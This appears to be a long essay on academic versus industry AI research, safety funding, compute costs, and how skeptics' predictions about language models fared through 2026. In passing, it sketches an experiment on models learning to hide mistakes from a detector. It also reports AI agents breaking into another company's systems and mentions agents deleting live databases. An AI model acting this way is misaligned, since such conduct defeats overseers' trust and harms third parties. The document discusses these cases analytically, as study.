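Companies hired about as many new AI PhDs in 2024 as in 2022, and universities accounted for most of the growth in hiring. Stanford HAI concluded that this challenges the idea of a brain drain. But 66 extra academic jobs are weak evidence for that conclusion, and many of them may be short research posts whose holders leave after a year or two.

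The change may not last. The Computing Research Association, whose annual Taulbee survey also supplied the numbers in the table, has published 2025 results for all computing PhDs, not just those in AI. In the departments that report every year, industry's share fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 54.8 percent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 percent in 2025. Across all American departments in the 2025 survey, 28 percent of graduates had no recorded job type, so a shift of a few points could be noise.

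Fewer established professors have moved to companies than headlines suggest. Ahmed and his co-authors found that companies' hiring of AI faculty from American universities had risen eightfold since 2006, but from a low starting point. In the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, which has 2025 figures from 109 departments, 39 percent of departing faculty had retired, 38 percent had gone to another academic job and 7.5 percent had left for industry. These figures cover all of computing, so the share leaving for industry could be much higher in AI. A professor who goes on leave to a company for two years may also not count as a departure.

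Some people return to academia from industry. Of the new hires whose previous job was recorded, 55 (13 percent) came from industry. Fifteen of them became teaching professors, and most of the others also took posts off the tenure track. Few took jobs that let them lead a research group. Departments that failed to fill a position most often said candidates had turned down their offers.

Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta let established academics keep part-time university posts so that they could go on training students. Professors disagree about whether such arrangements have become rarer. Joint appointments matter for safety research because they are one of the few ways for a doctoral student to work with someone who has inside access to a company's models.

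None of these records show what people believed. If the researchers who expected most from scaling were also the most willing to join companies, universities would have become more skeptical on average without anybody changing their mind, and hiring would partly explain the gap between academic and industry opinion. Joining a company could also change people's views, because a salary several times higher may attract researchers with no strong view about AGI, who may then adopt their colleagues' view.

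In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio addressed some of these people in an essay titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". It appeared shortly after two prominent resignations, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Employees who follow this advice give up their salary and their access to the most capable models, and a company may become less careful without its most worried employees. But people outside can publish without the company's approval, as the University of Washington researchers who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots" did. The newest hiring figures are for 2025, so it is too early to tell whether people are leaving and, if so, whether they are going to universities or nonprofits.

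### Who publishes, and who gets cited

As researchers moved to companies, universities' share of AI papers fell less than their share of the largest models. Between about 2000 and 2019, industry's share of AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points, but its share of AI papers rose only from 27 to 32 percent, according to Akcigit and colleagues. Companies built 11 percent of the largest models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. The United Nations University reports that industry built over 90 percent of notable models in 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing basic details, such as the size of the training data, for several of their most expensive systems.

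In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared what companies and universities publish about safety. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They found most of these by searching an open research database for phrases such as "language model", and added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

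To find work on safety and reliability, they first kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "alignment", "bias", "testing" or "trust". They then used an OpenAI language model to screen these papers, which eliminated most of them, and to sort the remaining 1,178 into eight topics. They divided credit by authorship, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half the paper and half its citations. The totals below apply this adjustment to all generative AI research.

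| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| of which Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| of which Google and DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| of which OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| of which Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

The companies' lead is even larger in safety and reliability research alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations than any of the six universities, mainly for work on alignment and testing models. Their lead is much smaller when measured by number of papers, although Google DeepMind still publishes more than any one of the universities.

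Strauss and colleagues read the citation counts as evidence that a few companies now drive the research agenda. The counts suggest that other researchers follow what these companies publish. But most people who cite papers are academics, so a high total mainly measures a company's influence on the literature. It can't show whether companies use what universities publish. In a footnote, Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that universities often establish the basic concepts that companies later refine, and the citations may then go to the company's version.

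The totals are also sensitive to a handful of famous papers. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions had about 13,000 citations, more than Berkeley's total in the table, but the dataset contains only an earlier version with no citations attached. Including it would widen the companies' lead. Companies can also be more selective about what they publish, since researchers at OpenAI, for example, don't need publications to get tenure. And papers about models that thousands of people use tend to attract more citations than other papers.

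### What both sides neglect

Universities and companies also study different topics, and research on ethics and bias now comes mostly from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched for words connected with eight areas of risk in everyday use, and found them in only 6 percent of university papers and 4 percent of company papers. Universities had 53 papers on misinformation to the companies' 8, 53 on medicine to their 9, and 3 on copyright to their 2. On errors such as invented facts, universities had 28 papers and companies 24, but the companies' rate was higher because they publish less than half as many papers overall. None of the papers on how models influence behaviour dealt with addiction or with users who form relationships with a chatbot, although families had already sued Character.AI over harm to teenagers.

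These searches were crude. The medical one used words like "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper on reading X-rays that contained none of them. The definition of safety was also broad, because the alignment topic included making models "functional, helpful, and harmless", and a company has commercial reasons to work on the first two. Still, the gaps are so wide that better search terms would not close all of them.

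Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk, which they say spread through the companies and eventually reached academia via centers like Russell's at Berkeley. A count of papers cannot establish either motive. They also get the order of that spread partly wrong, because professors already held grants for safety research in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded. Access to data explains the gap more simply. To study how people use a chatbot over several months, a researcher needs records of their conversations, and only the company has them. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give approved researchers structured access to these records, with legal protection for both sides.

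Estimates of how much AI research concerns safety depend on which papers are counted. Strauss and colleagues found that safety accounted for 12 percent of universities' papers on generative AI and 16 percent of companies'. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which looked at all of AI from 2017 to 2022, found about 2 percent. Both can be right, since most AI papers in that period had nothing to do with language models, and the observatory did not limit itself to a few leading institutions.

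Estimates for single companies are weaker. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 59 research posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 DeepMind papers from their titles. It found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling steeply at Anthropic. Finke accepted one reader's correction that the count left out a separate website where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. Another reader objected that companies publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable, so outsiders cannot calculate the share of effort that goes to safety. This problem is harder to fix, and it also affects the figures of Strauss and colleagues.

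### Company grants and a narrower field

Companies also influence outside research by funding it. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funders acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share acknowledging company money rose from under 2 percent before 2015 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Public bodies and nonprofits remained a much more important source of grants, supporting about half of all papers.

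From 2018 to 2022, 12 percent of the company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of those with other funders and 2 percent of those with none. Company-funded papers also tended to cite recent papers, and they cited one another more than they cited other work. These patterns are better evidence than citation totals of whether companies listen to academics, but the tilt toward company-funded work was only about 2 percent. Company scientists often have no grant to acknowledge, so some of the papers classed as unfunded may have come from companies. The sample also omits NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), which the database did not cover, and ends before ChatGPT could have had any effect.

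Collaboration between companies and universities followed a similar trend. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, took author affiliations directly from 20,549 papers at two large conferences from 2010 to 2023. About 9 percent had authors from both a company and a university. The share began to rise in 2017 or 2018, peaked around 2020 or 2021 and then fell. Universities led most of these collaborations. The most frequent company partners were Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the top ten, so these figures are weak evidence of academics' access to the developers whose models worry safety researchers most.

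In 2020, Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos compared the topics of AI preprints to see whether all this had narrowed the field. They found that variety had stopped growing, and that papers involving companies covered a smaller range of topics than purely academic ones. Company researchers specialised in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and worked less on other methods, ethics and uses such as health care. This fits Marcus's fear that easy successes would lead the field to neglect riskier ideas.

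Studying a narrower range of topics can be sensible when one method works much better than the others, and after 2020 language models replaced specialized methods for many tasks. The harm depends on what researchers abandon. Little is lost when they drop a rival design for image recognition and the existing one works, but if they abandon methods for verifying what a system will do, the gap may go unnoticed until someone needs those methods.

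Skeptics of the current approach use the same worry to argue for public money. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for a committee that represents academic computing researchers, objects to the idea that "AI is done, except for the scaling". It recommends exploring alternatives, such as neurosymbolic AI, hardware modelled on the brain and robots that learn by acting in the world. According to the paper, federal funds supported alternatives long before it was clear which would succeed. Hinton worked for many years on modest grants, which shows that such funding can produce results, though he was in Canada, and the paper gives no figures for how much governments spent on ideas that failed. Jensen, Danks and colleagues also belong to the community that would receive the money.

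### Public and philanthropic money

In 2021 the US government's civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI, while companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion. Much of the company spending went into products, so a single research laboratory may be a fairer comparison. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019. Company spending has since grown several times over.

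Public budgets have not kept up with company spending. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American academic computer science, had about $9 billion for all the sciences in 2024. The Trump administration proposed $3.9 billion for 2026. Congress approved about $8.75 billion instead, but departments deciding in 2025 how many students to admit could not have known it would.

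Money specifically for safety is much scarcer. Since 2023 four funders have announced sizeable programs that university researchers can apply to.

| Funder and program | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (2023) | $20 million, partly from Open Philanthropy | Almost entirely universities |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety science (2025) | $10 million for 27 projects | Mostly university researchers |
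| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, call for technical safety research (2025) | About $40 million | Universities, nonprofits, companies and individuals |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project (2025) | £15 million at first, later £27 million | Universities, nonprofits and companies in several countries |

Together these come to a little over $100 million over several years, about a fifteenth of what DeepMind cost Alphabet in 2019 alone. Universities will receive less than the total, because the two largest programs are also open to other applicants. The NSF's first round paid $10.9 million to 11 projects, enough to pay roughly five researchers for a year at the salaries that the best-paid 1 percent earned in industry in 2021.

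The comparison is discouraging but somewhat unfair. The FLI grants showed that $60,000 a year can pay for a useful project, and at that price $100 million would pay for well over a thousand project-years. The field started in 2015 with only $6.5 million. For a professor, the bigger difficulty may be that a doctorate takes about five years and most of these grants are shorter.

Some of the money comes from the companies being studied. Anthropic and Amazon supported the Alignment Project from the start, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million in 2026. A government institute chooses the projects, so this funding threatens independence less than a direct company grant would. But if a field relies on such contributions, its researchers would find it awkward to conclude that the donors should stop what they are doing.

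Governments have tried to supply computing power as well as grants. A US task force recommended in 2023 that the government spend $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computers, data and software for researchers. So far only a pilot exists, which opened in January 2024 and relies heavily on donations from companies. Britain spent £225 million on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 AI chips. Canada has run a national computing service for over a decade. Requests for its graphics processors rose 25-fold between 2013 and the early 2020s, and the service could meet only about a fifth of them.

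### What a few thousand dollars buys

A university group that cannot train a frontier model can still download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its weights, or pay a company for each question it sends to a closed model. The cost of working with an open-weight model follows from a standard rule of thumb. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word), so

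$$\text{cost} \approx \frac{6ND}{s} \times p$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens, $s$ the number of useful operations a chip performs in an hour and $p$ the hourly rent of the chip.

Suppose the group wants to know whether training a model on bad advice also teaches it to hide its mistakes, and whether a detector that reads the model's internal activity can tell when it does. The group fine-tunes an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second needs about three hours for this, which costs about $9 at $3 an hour. Repeating the experiment 100 times with different mixtures of good and bad advice costs about $900. Failed runs, idle chips and testing might multiply that by five, to $4,500. The group then asks each of three closed models 10,000 questions to see whether they hide mistakes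 too. At 2,000 tokens a question and $10 per million tokens, that adds $600.

The study costs about $5,000 in computing, far less than it costs to fund the student who runs it. With the open-weight model, she can change the weights, read the internal activity and give other groups everything they need to check her results, all without the company's permission. With the closed models, she sees only the answers. If she finds that one of them hides mistakes, she cannot tell which part of its training caused this, and the company may replace the model before her paper appears.

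The larger open-weight models are harder to handle. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, spread across two ordinary servers. Renting 16 such chips costs only $48 an hour, but splitting a model between machines and recovering when one of them fails requires specialised engineers, whom companies employ and most university groups do not. A group that settles for a smaller model is open to Bowman's complaint, because its results may not hold for the systems people actually use.

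Universities cannot afford the experiments needed to answer some questions. To find out whether changing the initial training would produce a safer model, the group would have to train one from scratch, on perhaps 15 trillion tokens instead of 10 million. By the same formula, a single run with 70 billion parameters would take 4.4 million chip-hours and cost about $13 million, more than the NSF's safety program paid to all 11 projects in its first round.

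## Since 2022: Predictions about the limits of language models, and how they fared

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, university skeptics did much of their most careful work by testing finished models, which costs far less than training them. Many of their claims were specific enough to check against later models.

Multiplication is a simple case. In *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023), Gary Marcus wrote that language models don't truly understand multiplication, no matter how much data they get. His evidence was a model with 2 billion parameters that had trained on 50 million arithmetic examples and still got many long products wrong. Seven months later Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber taught the smallest version of GPT-2, less than a tenth of that size, to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy. They let it write out the intermediate steps first and then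 removed the steps a few at a time, until it did the whole sum internally. With ordinary training the same network failed beyond four digits. More data had not helped much, as Marcus said, but a different way of training did. (A pocket calculator is still better.)

### Planning with scrambled words

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a former president of AAAI, has tested language models on planning since 2022. His group's best-known test uses Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves one block at a time to turn one set of stacks into another. A separate program checks that every move in a plan is legal and that the final stacks are right. The group also wrote a version that describes the same puzzles in unrelated words, so that picking up a block becomes "attack". A system that works from the stated rules should do equally well on both versions.

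GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary puzzles and fewer than one in twenty of the disguised ones. Kambhampati concluded that such models retrieve plans similar to those in their training data and cannot plan, which was a reasonable conclusion about the models of 2023.

In September 2024 his group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which was trained by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before it answers. It solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8 percent of the disguised ones. The best earlier model had scored 62.6 percent and under 5 percent. But on puzzles that needed 20 or more moves, o1-preview's score fell to 24 percent, and it recognised only 27 percent of impossible puzzles as impossible. A conventional planning program solved every ordinary puzzle in about a quarter of a second.

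A year later Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp compared GPT-5 with a strong conventional planner on problems of the kind used in planning competitions, and found that GPT-5 did about as well. Disguising the words in the problems still lowered GPT-5's score, though by less than it had lowered the scores of earlier models. So the claim that language models can't plan is false of current models. Critics were right that the models depended on familiar words, and by the end of 2025 that dependence had shrunk but not disappeared.

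Kambhampati's positive proposal has held up better. He wanted a language model to suggest plans and a separate, reliable program to check them and send back the errors. With such a checker, GPT-4 solved 82 percent of ordinary Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, but only about 10 percent of the disguised ones. The most famous AI result of 2026 came from the same arrangement, with a language model writing a proof and a program checking it.

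### Writing out the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking". They tested reasoning models on increasingly hard versions of four puzzles. The reasoning models beat ordinary ones on moderately hard puzzles, but both kinds of model failed completely beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, the reasoning models wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had room for more. Telling them the solution procedure hardly helped.

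One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a pile of disks of different sizes. The player must move the pile to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, one first moves the top $n-1$ out of the way, then moves the largest, then puts the $n-1$ back on top. If $M(n)$ is the number of moves,

$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1, \qquad \text{so } M(n) = 2^n - 1.$$

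A puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves to solve, and Apple's test required the model to list every one. The table is based on 10 tokens per move. Its last column gives the chance of a perfect list if each move independently has a 99.9 percent chance of being right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
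| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

Alex Lawsen of Open Philanthropy replied within days in a short paper written with Claude. He later said that it was partly a joke and contained mistakes, but some of its points were sound. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, could write at most 64,000 tokens, so at 10 tokens a move it could not have listed the solution for 13 or more disks, however well it understood the puzzle. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, but Apple still marked models wrong for not finding one. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models wrote it.

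The output limit doesn't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Marcus, who asked in a headline whether Apple had dealt language models "a knockout blow", pointed out that Claude got under 80 percent of the seven-disk puzzles right and almost none with eight disks, which need only 255 moves. A constant error rate per move doesn't explain the drop either, because a model that gets 80 percent right at seven disks should get about 64 percent right at eight, where the list of moves is twice as long. The models may have been cutting long answers short, as their output sometimes indicated. Apple had found a real weakness in carrying out a long procedure exactly, but this doesn't establish the conclusion about thinking in its paper's title. Few people could write out a thousand moves without a mistake, and that isn't taken as proof that they can't reason.

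By November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, mostly at the company Cognizant, had a language model solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Each call to the model received the current position and the strategy and produced one move. Further calls voted on that move until one answer led by three votes. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong votes agree with each other, the chance that the right answer is first to lead by $k$ is

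$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.998$ and $k = 3$, the vote goes wrong about once in 124 million moves, so the chance of getting a million moves in a row right is about 99 percent. Without voting, the chance is effectively zero. The researchers supplied the strategy, so this tested only execution, but execution was where the models in Apple's study had failed.

### LeCun's case for world models

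Yann LeCun has used the same arithmetic against language models in general. In talks from 2023 he supposed that each token has a small chance $e$ of taking an answer off course, so that an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. He said that fixing this would require a major redesign. The formula is correct if errors are independent and permanent. But the argument has failed as a general limit on how long a language model can stay on course, because reasoning models can detect a wrong step and go back, and voting among several answers or running checking programs catches other mistakes.

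In a podcast interview in January 2022, Yann LeCun predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains this. The prediction had failed by early 2023, when chatbots were correctly answering that the object would move.

His positive case is harder to judge. A world model predicts how a scene will change after an action, and LeCun wants it to make that prediction in a compressed description, because no program can foresee the position of every leaf on a tree. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder $E$ turns a camera image $x$ into a list of numbers, and a predictor $P$ estimates what that list will be after an action $a$. Training reduces

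$$\lVert P(E(x), a) - E(y) \rVert^2$$

where $y$ is the image that actually followed. To plan, a robot tries out sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one whose predicted result lies closest to the encoding of a picture of the goal. An encoder that gave every image the same numbers would make the error zero and be useless, so designers need additional measures to prevent that.

In June 2025 LeCun's colleagues at Meta trained such a system on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. In laboratories that were not in its training data, the system picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down in the right place in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. That is a good success rate for so little robot data, but it is too low for factory work.

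LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, a company for this work. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports from a July conference that he thinks large language models are a dead end. ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026) describes other researchers turning to world models because of the limits they see in chatbots.

He had called this technology doomed, but his argument has changed since 2022 and now allows large exceptions. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that at a press event in Seoul in October 2026, he granted that AI proves theorems and passes professional exams, and contrasted this with robots that struggle with chores a 10-year-old can do without training. The Korean report *Yann LeCun: "AI Rule over Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026) quotes him as saying at the same event that outside mathematics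 and software, current AI replays knowledge that people have already accumulated.

The claim about robots still stands, but it does not show that JEPA is the remedy. Two days later Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI Labs, proposed combining world models with vision-language-action models, which choose a robot's movements quickly, and cited research with a 70 percent success rate (Kim, 2026, in *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Gives Robots the "Ability to Predict the Future"*). Vision-language-action models usually start from a pretrained language model, so language models may turn out to be a component of these robot systems rather than a dead end.

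LeCun also draws conclusions about danger from these limits. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said that recent incidents, such as OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face in July, came from badly designed test environments and were "totally preventable". He may be right about the cause, but the agents did break into another company's systems without needing to understand the physical world.

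### When a language model calls a program

Marcus has always proposed hybrids of neural networks and symbols as the remedy, and he now argues that the industry has quietly adopted them. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) count systems that combine a language model with a code interpreter, which runs the code the model writes, as neurosymbolic. They also count AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for olympiad problems, in which a language model proposes steps and a proof checker called Lean verifies them. They complain that companies play down the symbolic half, so people credit the network with abilities that belong to the whole system. The complaint has some merit, since developers often report a model's best scores "with tools" and readers tend to overlook that qualifier.

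The objection is that the definition of neurosymbolic AI now covers almost everything. Belle and Marcus call the field a "broad church", and say that even AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is much in its spirit because its designers built in facts about geometry. They concede in a footnote that people dispute whether adding a Python interpreter counts in the same way as integrating a logic solver, but they don't pursue the question. If every program that uses another program qualifies, the prediction that AI would need symbols could hardly have failed.

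A narrower version of the claim is that the network itself needs symbolic structure, a question Fodor and Pylyshyn raised in 1988. Most of the evidence is against this version. In 2024 AlphaProof and a companion system reached silver-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems with the help of Lean, a proof checker. In 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in ordinary English, without a proof checker. Tools such as calculators still help a great deal, but engineers did not have to build symbol manipulation into the network before it could reason about mathematics.

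Belle and Marcus also rely on old evidence. They cite Lake and Baroni's SCAN experiment as evidence that networks struggle with structured reasoning, although a language model passed it in 2022, and they cite Kambhampati's 2022 results on planning. Bowman complained about this habit in 2021. Their points about explanations and guarantees are stronger, because nobody can yet prove that a large network will stay within given limits.

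Some prominent skeptics of language models also reject the symbolic methods proposed as a remedy. In Scientific American, Sutton calls adding a symbolic, more hand-crafted element "probably a mistake", and LeCun has said that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Doubt about scaling language models is common among academics (most respondents to a 2025 AAAI survey shared it), but the skeptics don't agree on an alternative.

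### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics was the hardest test of the skeptics' claims, because a proof is either valid or not and a new proof is not in the training data. Expert assessments went out of date within months. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that in June 2026 the best model solved six or seven of ten research problems set by mathematicians. In July, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Fortune (2026) that AI could not yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because language models fill gaps with plausible padding. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) described models as "nowhere near as capable" as experienced academic mathematicians.

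Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, was more careful. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) he called that month's results from OpenAI extraordinarily impressive. But he reasoned that models were not better than all humans at all of mathematics, because their speed would then have produced a flood of results, which had not appeared. He expected his post to become outdated quickly. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems.

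One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable takes one of $k$ colours and each rule links two variables, so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. If all the rules can hold together, a solution is easy to find. According to the conjecture, for any small $\epsilon$ and enough colours, it is NP-hard (in effect, hopeless for large cases) to tell puzzles in which a share $1-\epsilon$ of the rules can hold from puzzles in which at most $\epsilon$ can. The proof also has consequences for other problems, such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A fast method known since the 1990s always gets at least 87.8 percent of the best possible number of links, and the proof implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026) relates in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz,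 who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction was completely new.

Marcus replied the next day in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026). OpenAI had released almost nothing about its method, and he wrote that the system could be a real step toward AGI, or only a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality. He was right to complain about the secrecy. Zvi Mowshowitz later reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, which puts the success rate at around 9 percent. The Xena Project, a group that promotes Lean, found that about 45 percent of the papers came with computer-checkable code, though this doesn't tell us how the model used Lean in training.

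On 20 November, after months of work with Claude, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, lie on a single line. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step the next day with several different proof checkers. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Buzzard had been wrong about the date, but he has spent years promoting Lean, the tool that solved the problem of plausible padding.

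The title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) is ironic, but many people on social media read it as an insult to the models. The proof refutes the popular version of Bender and Koller's argument, that a language model can only rearrange what people have written, but not the original, which defines meaning in a way that no performance could satisfy.

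*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gives several reasons not to generalise from it. A gifted mathematician guided the work throughout. The proof runs to the equivalent of 250,000 pages, and nobody has yet drawn a new technique from it. The work depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that many people spent years writing, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, which did not generalise to much else.

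The first two reasons apply to this proof but not to the year's other results. OpenAI's model worked mostly from single prompts, and Moshkovitz found a new idea in one of its proofs. The dependence on checking is a better point, and Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. The chess comparison is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that many people use for other work.

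Narayanan's July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that AI improves fastest on tasks whose results a program can verify, and that creativity is the clearest example of a task nobody knows how to verify. The creativity he had in mind was the sudden discovery of a link between distant fields. He thought people manage this partly because they compress what they know into a few basic ideas and keep improving those ideas while they work on a problem, so that someone who sleeps on it comes back better prepared. In his view, current models cannot do this. The Riemann proof fits his distinction fairly well, since Lean could check every line. The new construction in the Unique Games proof is harder to reconcile with his judgement that models were nowhere near great creative discoveries.

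A narrower version of the prediction may still hold, because solving a famous problem doesn't require building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Noam Brown of OpenAI said in August that the company's model was doing neither.

### Reliability outside mathematics

Scores have also risen where proof checkers are not involved, so the gains do not depend entirely on them. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model got 8 percent of the full set right. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools. The first score was low partly because the organisers had kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. Bowman warned about this kind of test, but the rise to 74 percent is far more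 than any such bias would explain.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work because it tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as designing a product or producing an animation. It measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found that the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. No proof checker can judge an animation, so LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is too narrow. But the model still failed on nearly three fifths of the projects, and a client who can't tell in advance which ones will fail has to check them all.

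Narayanan's group at Princeton studied that problem directly. As he describes the work in his keynote, they asked why people use AI for so much less than it seems able to do, found that unreliability was the most common complaint, and set out to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They grouped ten to twelve measures under four headings:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent that succeeds at a task once will succeed again.
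- **Robustness:** whether it copes with small changes in its surroundings.
- **Calibration:** whether it can look back over its own work and tell if it succeeded.
- **Operational safety:** whether its failures are recoverable, or more like deleting a company's live database.

Average accuracy does not show the first of these. Suppose one agent always succeeds at the same 70 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 30, while another has a 70 percent chance on every task. Both score 70 percent on a benchmark. If each attempts every task five times, the first gets 70 tasks right all five times, and the second gets only about 17 right all five times, since $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$. A business could hand those 70 tasks to the first agent but could not safely hand any to the second. None of the agent benchmarks the group looked at distinguished between these two kinds of agent.

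The group used two benchmarks to test models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically in that time, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Narayanan concluded that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without supervision. For example, a chatbot that drafts contracts for a lawyer to check is general-purpose and does high-stakes work, but the lawyer has to supervise it.

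The study used only two benchmarks and came before the models of late 2026. Better results on the Remote Labor Index do not settle whether agents are reliable, because a score of 41.3 percent does not show whether an agent would succeed at the same projects on a second try. The strongest models also still make errors. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. That is a small share, but the same error rate would be alarming in an agent that makes payments. The claim that reliability lags behind ability is probably the best supported of the skeptics' claims, though the person who made it does not call himself a skeptic.

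### Slow adoption

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that reorganising work around AI will take decades, so nobody can confirm or refute it twenty months after Narayanan and Kapoor published it. Their evidence comes from jobs that people expected AI to eliminate. About ten years ago, Hinton said radiologists would be practically extinct within five years. According to the keynote, their number has grown, although they use AI eagerly. Machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the employment of translators has stayed roughly level. In software, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job, with the rest being deciding what to build and understanding the result well enough to take responsibility for it.

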